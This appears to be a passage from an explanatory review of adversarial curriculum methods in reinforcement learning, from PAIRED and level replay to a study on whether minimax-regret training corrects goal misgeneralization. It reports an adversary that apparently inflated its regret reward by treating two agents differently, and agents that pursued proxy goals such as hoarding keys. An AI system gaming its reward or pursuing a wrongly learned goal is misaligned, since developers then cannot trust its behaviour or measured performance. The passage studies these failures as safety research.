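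Monette and colleagues simplify the adversary's side to get a guarantee. Their adversary adjusts the probabilities of a finite set of levels and earns a bonus for spreading probability across them, which gives it a single best choice against any given learner. They prove that their algorithm then reaches a point where neither side can gain much by a small change. This guarantee is weaker than success on every solvable level, because a much better policy may exist further away. In their experiments, they dropped some of the proof's assumptions to get better results, and outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

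### Results in mazes and on web pages

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random levels and with an adversary that minimized the learner's return, using mazes in which the learner saw only a small square around itself. During training, PAIRED's adversary built mazes with increasingly long routes to the goal, and the learner became able to solve them. The other two methods did not produce this progress.

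They then tested the learners on layouts none of them had trained on. All three methods did well when only the number of obstacles changed, though the adversary that minimized return produced weaker learners with 50 obstacles. The differences were larger on the two hardest layouts, which a person had designed. The table shows the success rates over ten trials for each of five training runs.

| Training levels | Labyrinth | Maze |
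|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Lowest return | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

In a separate experiment with a simulated one-legged robot, an adversary was rewarded for lowering the robot's return. Once the adversary's forces were no longer limited, it drove the return to zero, while PAIRED kept the task feasible. Jaques and Dennis also report a test in which the adversary built practice websites, starting with a few elements per page and increasing to many. Learners trained with an improved version of PAIRED completed 75% of a standard set of web tasks, four times as many as those trained with the strongest competing curriculum.

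These results show that the choice of training levels can greatly improve a learner's ability to handle new ones. They are weaker evidence about safety. Dennis and colleagues write of "hopefully detecting troublesome cases before they appear in deployment settings", but they measured success rates on new layouts and did not test whether the adversary had found the finished learner's failures. The best learners still failed in 82% of trials on the Maze layout, so a person could easily design a level that defeated them.

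### Failures that both agents share

PAIRED can detect a protagonist's failure only if the antagonist does better in the same environment. When both agents fail, the estimated regret is zero, as it is for a maze with no path to the goal.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, show how this can leave a whole class of levels out of training. They added a key and a locked door to the mazes. In most random layouts the learner can ignore both and take another route to the goal, but in a few the door blocks the only route. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the learner, so if neither has learned to use the key, both fail when they need it. The adversary then gets no reward for building such levels, and neither agent gets practice using the key. PAIRED's learners did extremely poorly on test mazes that required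 the key, while learners trained on random levels solved 52% of them.

A stronger antagonist would help, and Dennis and colleagues tried two ways to provide one. In the first, they trained a population of agents and measured regret as the best agent's return minus the population's average. In the second, whichever of two agents was doing better served as the antagonist. Both did worse than ordinary PAIRED in the mazes, possibly because the adversary could no longer coordinate with the same partner throughout. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) also warns that if the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can't go on training the learner.

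The adversary can also increase regret by treating the two agents differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, describes a robotics trial of PAIRED in which the adversary changed the resistance of the robot's joints during each episode. It appeared to tell the agents apart, making the task harder for the learner and easier for the antagonist. The researchers did not establish how, but the adversary may have distinguished the agents by the different states they moved through. This could not happen in the maze experiments, because the adversary finished each level before either agent entered it.

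### Training the adversary

The adversary also has a difficult learning problem. In a maze, it chooses among 169 tiles for each object and receives one reward after the level is complete, with no indication of which walls affected that reward. Both agents are also changing, so a level that earned a high reward earlier in training may earn nothing later.

How the adversary places objects can determine whether it learns. Dennis and colleagues tried an adversary that went through the grid tile by tile and chose what to put on each. Its learners ended up solving mazes whose shortest route averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 when the adversary chose a location for each object. They suspect that an untrained adversary working tile by tile builds mostly impossible mazes, which give it no regret to learn from.

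Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, identified two ways PAIRED fails. In mazes, the adversary's choices became less and less random until it was building a narrow range of levels. When it could place up to 60 obstacles, its mazes grew emptier during training.

In a car-racing simulator, the learner fell behind the antagonist and never caught up. The adversary shaped each track by placing 12 points, and early in training it found tracks on which the antagonist did much better. The tracks then became simpler, but after five million steps the learner still couldn't drive round a plain circuit that the antagonist found easy. The adversary had found easy tracks with high regret, as its reward encouraged, but the learner failed to learn from them.

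Mediratta and colleagues tested three fixes. The first gave the adversary and both agents an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping their choices varied. The second was behaviour cloning, which penalizes the learner when its action probabilities differ from the antagonist's. In the two-way version, the antagonist also copies the learner. The third replaced the learned adversary with a search that makes random edits to levels, but this helped less than the entropy bonus in mazes.

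The table compares the results with the replay methods of the time, which store promising levels and train on them again. The maze figures are average success rates on 12 test mazes, and the racing figures are average returns on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits.

| Training environment | Original PAIRED | Entropy bonus | Entropy bonus and cloning | Replay method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, 25 obstacles | 24% | 45% | 59% | 64% |
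| Mazes, 0 to 60 obstacles | 21% | 52% | 47% | 61% |
| Car racing | 26 | 498 | 641 | 531 |

The entropy bonus accounts for most of the improvement. Cloning without it helped in racing and in one of the maze settings, but lowered the success rate in the 25-obstacle mazes to 18%. The table also shows only the better direction of cloning for each environment, which was one-way in mazes and two-way in racing. The other direction did worse than the entropy bonus alone in the 25-obstacle mazes and in racing, so a developer would have to tune the method for each new environment. Cloning also makes the two agents more alike, so they are more likely to fail on the same levels, which is a disadvantage for finding failures.

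Later tests were less favourable to learned adversaries. Mead and colleagues found that PAIRED did about as well as random levels in standard mazes but took twice as much computing time. They also trained an adversary of the same design with an estimate of regret that needs no antagonist. Learners trained on its levels solved only 34% of the test mazes, compared with 76% for those trained on random levels. On mazes that required a key, the figures were 8% and 52%. They attribute much of the gap to a lack of variety in the adversary's levels, which persisted despite an entropy bonus.

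Their alternative, DEGen, builds each level while the learner explores it. The learner sees a square of 5 × 5 tiles, and the adversary fills in only the tiles that have just come into view. The adversary is rewarded after each stage of building, so it can learn which additions caused trouble, and it spends no effort on parts of the maze that the learner never sees. DEGen's learners solved 96% of the standard test mazes and 93% of those that required a key. When Mead and colleagues enlarged the training levels from 13 × 13 to 21 × 21 tiles, its learners still solved 80% of the key mazes, while the better of two replay methods solved 43%.

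DEGen took about 26 hours per training run, roughly four times as long as the replay methods. It also requires knowing which settings affect what the learner is currently observing, which is simple in a grid but hard in a three-dimensional game or on a real robot. It also has a weakness much like PAIRED's. To avoid rewarding impossible levels, it gives a score of zero to any level the learner has never solved, even if that level is solvable.

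## Replaying, editing and scoring levels

DEGen kept the learned adversary and made its task easier, but most methods since PAIRED have dropped the adversary. They generate levels at random, or by making small random changes to existing ones, and store those that seem hardest for the learner. This avoids retraining an adversary in small steps whenever the learner's weaknesses change, because stored levels can be used at once. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* reports that learners trained this way surpassed PAIRED's maze results well before 250 million steps, although PAIRED had trained for 3 billion. The paper suggests that regret may depend on only a few features of a level, which would make high-regret levels easy to find by chance.

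### Prioritized level replay

Robust prioritized level replay, the version recommended in that paper, alternates at random between two kinds of episode:

- **Search.** The program generates a random level, runs the learner on it without training, and scores the result. If the score is high enough, the level replaces a lower-scoring one in the store.
- **Replay.** The program draws a level from the store, trains the learner on it and updates its score.

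Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the usual formula for the probability of drawing stored level i:

P(i) = (1 − τ) × (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + τ × (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The highest-scoring level has rank 1, and a smaller β concentrates practice on the top few. With three stored levels, β = 1 and τ = 0, the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%. The second term favours levels that have not been drawn recently, where c is the number of draws so far and Cᵢ is the value of c when level i was last drawn. Old scores reflect an earlier policy, so revisiting these levels can reveal that the learner has lost a skill.

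Training only on replayed levels has a theoretical justification, even though it discards usable data. Suppose returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, and a share p of training uses the highest-regret levels while the rest uses random ones. At equilibrium, the learner's largest regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p). If returns run from 0 to 1 and half the training uses random levels, that margin is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. The margin falls to zero when all the training uses the highest-regret levels. In the car-racing simulator, learners that trained only on replayed tracks made half as many updates as those that trained on all tracks, but drove the Formula 1 circuits better.

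As with PAIRED, the guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium. The store also contains only levels that the random generator proposed. If one random level in 100,000 exposes a particular fault, a batch of 5,000 has about a 5% chance of including one.

### Editing the stored levels

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes the search less dependent on luck by editing levels after each replay. ACCEL makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding a wall or moving the goal, and runs the learner on the result without training. It stores the edited level if the score is high enough. In mazes, ACCEL starts from empty rooms and builds up complicated layouts, because simple ones drop out of the store once the learner has mastered them.

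The researchers tested the learners on mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, far larger than any in training. ACCEL's learners solved 53%, those trained with replay alone solved 25%, and the other methods failed. On a simulated two-legged walker, ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible performance across five kinds of terrain, almost three times the figure for replay alone. In a smaller version of the walking task, ACCEL's walkers still failed on 88% of sampled terrain that combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

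ACCEL relies on the assumption that a small edit changes regret only slightly, so the neighbours of a hard level tend to be hard too. This assumption fails in the key-and-door mazes that Mead and colleagues used, because moving one door can turn an easy maze into one that requires a new skill. It also fails for an edge case that needs three unusual features at once. If no single feature causes any regret, ACCEL has no basis for storing the intermediate levels that would lead to the combination.

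### Three scores for the same level

Replay and editing both use the score to choose which levels the learner practises on. The two common estimates of regret use a value network, trained alongside the policy, to predict V(s), the return from the current state.

**Positive value loss** averages how much better an episode went than the network predicted, counting worse-than-predicted steps as zero:

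(1/T) × Σₜ max(Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ, 0), where δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

T is the length of the episode, and λ controls how much weight later steps get.

**The maximum-return estimator**, known as MaxMC, compares the prediction with the highest return the learner has ever had on that level:

(1/T) × Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

**Learnability** doesn't estimate regret at all. It is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the learner succeeds.

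Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the learner succeeds in one attempt out of four. With γ and λ set to 1, the inner sum in positive value loss is the final return minus the prediction. If the network correctly predicts 0.25 throughout, the successful attempt scores 0.75 and the three failures score 0, for an average of 0.19. MaxMC gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is the true regret if a perfect policy would always succeed. Learnability is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19, the same as positive value loss.

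If we add a second maze that the learner always solves but that looks identical to the first through the learner's small window, the network can't distinguish the two and predicts roughly their average, 0.6, for both.

| Maze | Prediction | Positive value loss | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved one time in four | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Solved one time in four | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
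| Always solved | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

With the wrong prediction, positive value loss ranks the mastered maze four times as high as the hard one, and MaxMC cannot separate them.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found much the same in practice. They took a trained policy for a simulated robot that steers by laser range readings, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many levels the policy had mastered scored highly. They suspect that the value network predicts badly when the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

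Scoring levels by the exact failure rate produced some of the best learners when only solvable levels were included, so regret itself was not the problem. The same score did poorly when impossible levels were included.

### Training on levels the learner sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability, typically generates 5,000 random levels, runs the current policy on all of them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). Half of each training batch comes from this set and half consists of random levels. The method rebuilds the set every 50 updates.

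They also designed a test that is more directly relevant to safety than a handful of hand-made mazes. It runs the trained learner ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels and selects the few per cent with the lowest success rates. It then runs the learner again on those levels and reports the new success rate, so levels where the learner did badly only by chance don't distort the result. In the single-robot task, all the methods had similar average success rates, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst levels. In standard mazes, most methods performed similarly on the hand-made levels but differed on this test.

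Learnability helps choose what the learner should practise next, but it is a poor guide to where the learner is unsafe. A level that the learner fails once in 100 attempts scores 0.0099, against a maximum of 0.25. A solvable level that it always fails scores zero, the same as one it has mastered, although a developer would urgently want to know about that failure. The method also needs many runs per level and, in its present form, works only on deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

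### Scoring disappointment

Mead and colleagues propose a score based on how far an episode falls short of the network's predictions. They argue that positive value loss rewards the wrong surprises, because hard levels tend to go worse than expected. Their score, maximised negative advantage, starts from the most promising point the learner reached. Leaving out discounting, the calculation for the n steps after step t is:

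Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = max over j from 0 to n of [rewards in the first j steps + V(sₜ₊ⱼ)] − [rewards in all n steps + V(sₜ₊ₙ)]

The first part approximates what a better policy could have earned. If the level involves no chance and the predictions are right, a policy could repeat the learner's actions up to the most promising point and expect the predicted return from there. The final score averages G over different values of n and all the steps of the episode.

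The version that runs to the end of the episode ranks the two similar-looking mazes correctly. A failed attempt returns 0 against a prediction of 0.6, a shortfall of 0.6, while a successful attempt has no shortfall. Three quarters of attempts at the hard maze fail, so it averages 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the mastered maze scores 0. A network that predicts returns that are too high could also give an impossible maze a high score, so levels the learner has never solved score zero.

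The score is an average over steps, so DEGen can divide it among the stages of building a level. When the adversary fills in a few tiles, its reward is the sum of G over the steps the learner takes before the next tiles come into view, divided by T.

The new score also helped methods without a learned adversary. In mazes that required a key, replay did extremely poorly with either of the older estimates, but replay with maximised negative advantage was the strongest baseline for DEGen. Sampling for Learnability also did poorly in these mazes. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final outcome alone may provide too little information when a few levels need a much more complex policy.

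A bad score can also be a sign that the learner is deteriorating. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents with replay on physics puzzles of three sizes. On the largest puzzles, replay kept prioritizing levels with low learnability. Meanwhile, the network's weights grew, its internal representations became less varied, and its predictions got worse at ranking good outcomes above bad ones.

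They then limited the size of the weights and had the value network predict a distribution over ranges of return instead of a single number. These changes improved results for replay, ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability without altering how any of them chose levels. The experiments don't establish which kind of deterioration had hurt the results, but they show that a persistent failure in training may occur because the learner has stopped learning well, not because the level is especially hard.

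### Failures that training cannot remove

Even a perfect regret score would have the weakness illustrated by the T-shaped mazes, where the learner has to guess which way to turn. Beukman and colleagues showed the problem more starkly with a game of 64 levers, one of which is correct. The correct lever gives a reward of 1, and any other gives −1. The adversary can show the learner the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplies these rewards by ten.

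When the answer is hidden, a learner that guesses earns an average of 10 × (1/64 − 63/64), or about −9.7. The best return is 10, so its regret is about 19.7 and cannot go lower. When the answer is visible, regret can never exceed 2. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore always hides the answer, and the learner gets no practice at pulling a lever it has been shown. In the experiment, replay with exact regret produced a learner that performed badly even when it could see the answer. That learner still met the minimax-regret standard, because its largest regret was as low as possible.

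ReMiDi, their remedy, preserves the learner's behaviour on these levels while a new adversary searches the rest. The learner can change its response only to sequences of observations and actions that couldn't occur on the earlier levels. Worst-case regret on the remaining levels can't rise, because the learner can always keep its old behaviour. It may not fall as low as it could without the restrictions from earlier rounds.

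In the lever game, ReMiDi matched replay when the answer was hidden and always chose correctly when it was visible. In another test, the adversary could give simulated robots either an ordinary walking task or a task that required one particular action they had no way of knowing. Replay trained mostly on the impossible task, and its half-cheetah robot scored −19 at walking, compared with 321 under ReMiDi.

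The researchers built these environments to cause stagnation, and they note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many standard benchmarks. One reason is that crude regret estimates don't settle firmly on the levels where regret is highest, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which sequences are possible on each level. This is easy to compute in a small game but probably not in a realistic simulator.

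Scoring levels by learnability doesn't avoid the problem. A learner that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the maze keeps the maximum score of 0.25 throughout training. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also measuring whether the success rate is changing, because it would stay flat on a level decided by chance.

### When rare conditions become common in training

Concentrating on hard levels changes how often the learner encounters each condition. This is harmless if the learner can see the condition, but it can teach the wrong behavior if the condition is hidden. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car and ice that is hard to spot. If ice is far more common in training than on real roads, the car may learn to drive very slowly even in fine weather.

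In one of their test games, the learner reaches the end of a series of rooms and eats either an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. If the apple is correct in 70% of levels, choosing it gives an average reward of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, while choosing the banana gives 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the banana is better. The apple becomes better once it is correct in more than 10/13, or about 77%, of levels. A curriculum that raises the share of levels where the apple is correct from 70% to 80% therefore teaches the learner to choose the apple, which is the wrong choice at the original 70%.

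A simple remedy is to fix hidden conditions at their true frequency and let the curriculum vary everything else. This works in the fruit example, but a driver trained this way would seldom practise on ice. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, keeps the icy tracks and corrects what the learner concludes from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and resamples the hidden ice based on its true frequency and what the learner has observed so far in the drive. This simulator runs the learner's action, and the learner trains on the result. The learner still practises handling the situations that icy tracks produce, without coming to expect ice everywhere.

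They tested the methods on Formula 1 circuits with invisible ice. In the true distribution, ice covered about 6% of the track on average. The table shows average returns.

| Ice on the track | Random levels | Replay | Replay with true ice frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

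Plain replay did worst in every row because it exposed the learner to less ice than random sampling did, not because it made the learner too cautious. Replay probably favored dry tracks because returns are higher there, which makes larger regret possible. An adversary rewarded for regret can therefore avoid the dangerous condition that a developer most wants it to explore. SAMPLR corrects for this only if the developer knows how common the hidden condition is and has a simulator that can be reset to any state.

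### Keeping generated levels realistic

ACCEL's score has no term for how plausible a level is, so repeated edits can lead to situations that would never arise in use. Adaptive stress testing addressed this by penalizing unlikely disturbances, but that requires a known probability for each one, and no such probabilities exist for the shape of a mug or the look of a street.

Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, measure distance from real examples instead. Their method, DRAGEN, trains a network to compress each example, such as a 3D object, into a short list of numbers and to rebuild it from them. A second network predicts from those numbers how badly the current policy will do. To create a harder object, the program starts from an existing one, z₀, and adjusts the numbers z to increase

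predicted cost of z − κ × distance between z and z₀

where κ sets how heavily distance counts. The program then rebuilds an object from the adjusted numbers, adds it to the training set and retrains the policy. A mug might come back with a narrower opening, for instance, but it would still be a mug.

DRAGEN also limits how quickly the predicted cost can change with distance. If that limit is L and a set of objects is within an average distance ρ of the training set, its average predicted cost exceeds the training set's by at most Lρ. The bound applies to the predicted cost, so the true cost can exceed it if the predictor's estimates are too low.

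Ren and Majumdar tested the policies on a real robot arm with 40 common objects, using three trained policies for each method. DRAGEN's policies failed on 4 of 120 grasps. Policies trained with objects made by randomly joining simple shapes failed on 12, and those trained on the original objects alone failed on 19. In a second task, which used images of city streets, DRAGEN had trouble generating fine detail. DRAGEN helped when the test images showed dusk instead of morning light, but in rain it only matched the best alternative.

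A limit on distance also excludes edge cases that look nothing like the training data. The limit isn't strict, because the penalty restricts the change in each round, and a round can start from objects generated in earlier ones. The total drift over 30 rounds could therefore be much larger than the drift in any single round.

### Choosing tasks and writing levels as code

All these methods vary the level and keep the task fixed. An agent that follows instructions can also fail because of an unusual combination of task and level. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) applies replay and editing to pairs of tasks and levels. Each task is a short sequence of conditions, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. Most random pairs in the main experiment are impossible, for example because the task involves a red door and the level has no doors.

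Learners trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems, while those trained with replay or ACCEL did far better. ACCEL did better than replay on the hardest problems. Some of its edits reuse partial successes. If the learner completes the first half of a task and then gets stuck, the program can turn that half into a separate task or start a new level where the learner stopped.

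Mitsides and colleagues have a language model write levels as Python programs. Their method, DiCode, trains an agent for Craftax, a survival game in which players must gather materials and make tools before they can handle later dangers. DiCode selects a level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing variants are all still too hard. The language model receives a description of that level and the agent's success rates, then describes a new level and writes its code. It can change the map, the starting equipment and the rules of combat. In one case the agent had learned to make iron armour when the level provided materials and workstations, so the model wrote a version that didn't provide them.

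DiCode's agents scored 48.6 on unseen Craftax worlds, compared with 41.6 for the best alternative. They defeated one late-game enemy in 15% of episodes and another in 11%, while agents trained by the other methods never beat either. DiCode had an advantage in this comparison because the other curricula could choose only the random seed that determines the terrain. When the language model could set goals but not change the levels, the score fell to 42.8. When the model received no information about the agent, the score was 41.1, so most of the gain depended on adapting the levels to what the agent could already do.

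A language model could in principle write situations that a list of numerical settings can't produce, which would widen the search for edge cases considerably. DiCode instead aims for levels of middling difficulty, and Mitsides and colleagues measured progress in the game, not how many of the finished agent's failures the levels exposed. Because the generated code can change the rules, a developer would also have to reproduce any failure in the original game before counting it as a fault in the agent.

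## Whether adversarial levels correct a wrongly learned goal

Harder levels make learners more capable, but they might only have taught the agent that ignored its coin to reach the right-hand end faster. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested whether a regret-seeking adversary also corrects a wrongly learned goal. Their study is the most direct test of environment design on a safety failure.

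### Earlier demonstrations

The coin game was one of several demonstrations by Langosco and colleagues. In another, they trained agents to reach a yellow diamond in a maze, then offered them a red diamond and a yellow line. The agents tended to go to the line, so they had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. A third game rewarded agents for opening chests with keys. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents collected every key, although they could use only half.

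Language models can fail in the same way. In an example from *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post accompanying the paper *Goal Misgeneralization*, the model Gopher evaluates arithmetic expressions and asks the user questions even when it already has every value it needs. It had learned from its examples to ask at least one question.

Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, recalled in a reply collected in *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies* that his team had to adjust the setup of one demonstration quite a bit to get clean results. In that demonstration, agents in a game kept gathering shields after shields had stopped being useful. He said two other examples, found in existing systems, had needed no such work.

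### Levels that separate two goals

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main example, a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and "go to the corner" is a proxy goal that usually produces the same behaviour.

When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse earns the same reward whether it pursues the cheese (the true goal) or the corner (the proxy), because the shortest path to both is the same. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there earns nothing, so these levels separate the two goals. Formally, a level separates them by C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a true return more than C below the best possible.

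Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β their share in deployment. The dangerous case is a very small α and a large β, because training then rarely penalizes a mistake that matters in most situations the learner will meet.

### The two theorems

V(π; Λ) is the average true return of policy π on a distribution of levels Λ, and V*(Λ) is the best average any policy could get on Λ. Returns range from 0 to 1. Real training never reaches an optimum, so both theorems hold when training stops within a small distance ε of it.

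**Average return permits the wrong goal.** If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in use and satisfies both

V(π; Λ_train) ≥ V*(Λ_train) − ε

V(π; Λ_use) < V*(Λ_use) − βC

**Minimax regret rules it out.** If the largest regret of π is within ε of the lowest achievable, then for every distribution Λ_use over the available levels

V(π; Λ_use) ≥ V*(Λ_use) − ε

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in only one of every 1,000 training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner behaves perfectly on the other 999 and loses at most 1 on the remaining level, so ignoring the cheese lowers its average return by at most 0.001. Training could easily stop before correcting such a small loss. An adversary that maximizes regret supplies only levels with the cheese away from the corner. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, reaching cheese 20 steps away gives a return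 of 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. The mouse that runs to the corner gets 0, so it now loses nearly all the available return.

The proof of the second theorem relies on the learner seeing the whole level. A single policy can then act optimally on every level, so the lowest achievable regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. If the adversary falls short of the maximum regret by η, the guarantee weakens only to ε + η. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible distribution must be an approximate minimax-regret policy, however the developer trained it.

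The guarantee is weaker when the learner can't see everything. Its margin then grows by the difference between the regret that no policy can avoid on the adversary's levels and the equivalent regret in use. If the adversary can supply the T-shaped mazes described earlier, where the learner has to guess, the theorem doesn't protect a learner used in ordinary mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest addressing this with a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues.

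The first theorem shows only that a policy with the wrong goal can pass as nearly optimal. Whether training produces such a policy depends on which policies a neural network learns most readily, so answering this requires experiments.

### Three small worlds

The experiments used three grid worlds modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues, each 13 tiles square with random walls. In Cheese on a Dish, touching the dish ends the episode. In Keys and Chests, the proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake, which does little harm when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

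| World | Usual levels | Separating levels | Share of separating levels that random training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed independently | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

They varied the share of separating levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines, and compared domain randomization with robust level replay and ACCEL, which also edits stored levels. They ran each regret-based method with two estimators of regret. One subtracted the learner's current average return on a level from the highest return achieved there so far. The other calculated the best possible return exactly, which in Keys and Chests meant checking 21,600 orders of collection. This calculation is infeasible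 in realistic environments, so the second estimator stands in for a better one than developers now have.

This experiment is close to the planted-flaw test proposed at the start, since the adversary received only estimates of regret. The researchers tested each learner on 256 separating levels and checked that low scores came from the wrong goal and not from incompetence. The failing learners still did well on the usual levels, but on the separating levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

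Random training failed at shares below those in the table. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to prevent the failure in their game, but they tried no smaller share. In two of these three worlds, 2% would not have been enough.

The regret-based methods generally still learned the right goal when a smaller share of levels separated it from the wrong one. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned it with 1% separating levels, and some needed fewer. ACCEL with exact regret learned the right goal in all three worlds at every share tested above zero, including one level in 100,000. Going by the study's settings, a run of ACCEL in either cheese world generated about 1.6 million random levels, of which only about 16 would have separated the goals at that share. ACCEL kept such levels because their regret was high, then filled its store with variations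 on them.

The regret-based methods took about twice as long per run, but the extra computing doesn't explain the difference. To test this, the researchers extended random training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. The longer training gradually corrected the wrong goal when 0.1% of levels were separating. At lower shares, it still did worse than most regret-based methods had after 200 million steps.

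An adversary rewarded for lowering the learner's return made the results worse, and the learner failed even on the usual levels. In Cheese in the Corner, typically about 80% of the stored levels had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of randomly generated usual levels.

The adversary's levels didn't always have to resemble the test levels for the learner to generalize correctly. In one experiment, the separating levels placed the cheese only in a small region around the corner, while the test placed it anywhere. Some regret-based learners still generalized correctly, but learners trained on random levels did badly for every size of region. This matters for safety because a developer may be able to simulate mild versions of a situation but not the extreme ones.

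The researchers took one trained mouse from each setting and tested it in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. With better methods and higher shares of separating levels, the mouse fetched the cheese from more positions, but even the corrected learners failed at some. An average over many levels could easily hide a failure at one position, so a developer would still need to search the finished policy for such failures.

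A small fraction of agents may also behave unlike the rest. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) revisited the yellow-line experiment using Langosco and colleagues' code and found that about 1 in 500 agents were outliers in how they learned to solve a task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained eight agents for each setting in Cheese in the Corner, far too few to expect an exception that rare.

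### When the adversary missed the goal

When the random generator never moved the cheese, replay could not find levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and agents trained with replay pursued the proxy. Even when such levels appeared, each method except ACCEL with exact regret failed if the share of these levels was below some threshold.

ACCEL makes new levels by editing existing ones. In the main experiments, its edits changed only details such as the walls or the mouse's starting point, so they could produce variants of a separating level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one. The researchers then tried a version whose edits could place the cheese anywhere, or switch a level between plentiful keys and plentiful chests. This version prevented the failure even when the generator supplied no separating levels.

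That result is modest, because the developer has to make the cheese's position editable, and a developer who thought of that could have placed the cheese at random from the start. Regret-based search is more useful when an environment has thousands of settings and nobody knows which ones separate the intended goal from a proxy. The three worlds were too simple to test this, since each had one known proxy and one known way to expose it.

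The most worrying failure occurred in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse than random training. This estimator calculates regret as the learner's best return on a level minus its average return there. If a level has three chests and the learner opens only one on every attempt because it is collecting keys, its true regret is 2, ignoring discounting. But its best and average returns are both 1, so the estimated regret is 0. On an ordinary level where it averages 2.5 chests and has once opened 3, the estimate is 0.5. The adversary would therefore keep the ordinary level and discard the one that exposes the wrong goal.

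The estimator fails here because a learner with a firmly established wrong goal never shows what it could have achieved. PAIRED had the same difficulty with locked doors when neither of its agents had learned to use the key. ACCEL's level editing then became a disadvantage, probably because it multiplied the wrong levels. Mead and colleagues have since proposed a better score, but they tested whether learners could solve mazes, not which goal the learners had acquired.

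### Why learners settle on a proxy

In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues biased the learner towards the proxy by encoding the dish's position six times in its input and the cheese's position once. When they encoded each position once, all the methods, including random training, were fairly robust even with few separating levels. Extra copies of the dish's position made random training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 1% threshold in the table therefore depends partly on how prominent the researchers made the proxy.

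Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this tendency in mazes containing coloured shapes. They trained 108 agents to reach either one object or two different objects in successive stages, then recorded which object each agent chose from 276 pairs. A single ranking of the objects for each agent correctly predicted its more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, and goals from the first stage persisted after the second.

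Because early goals persist, an adversary introduced late in training might not correct them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used adversaries from the start of training, before the learner had settled on any goal. Brown and Young used no adversary, so neither study shows how well an adversary can change an established goal.

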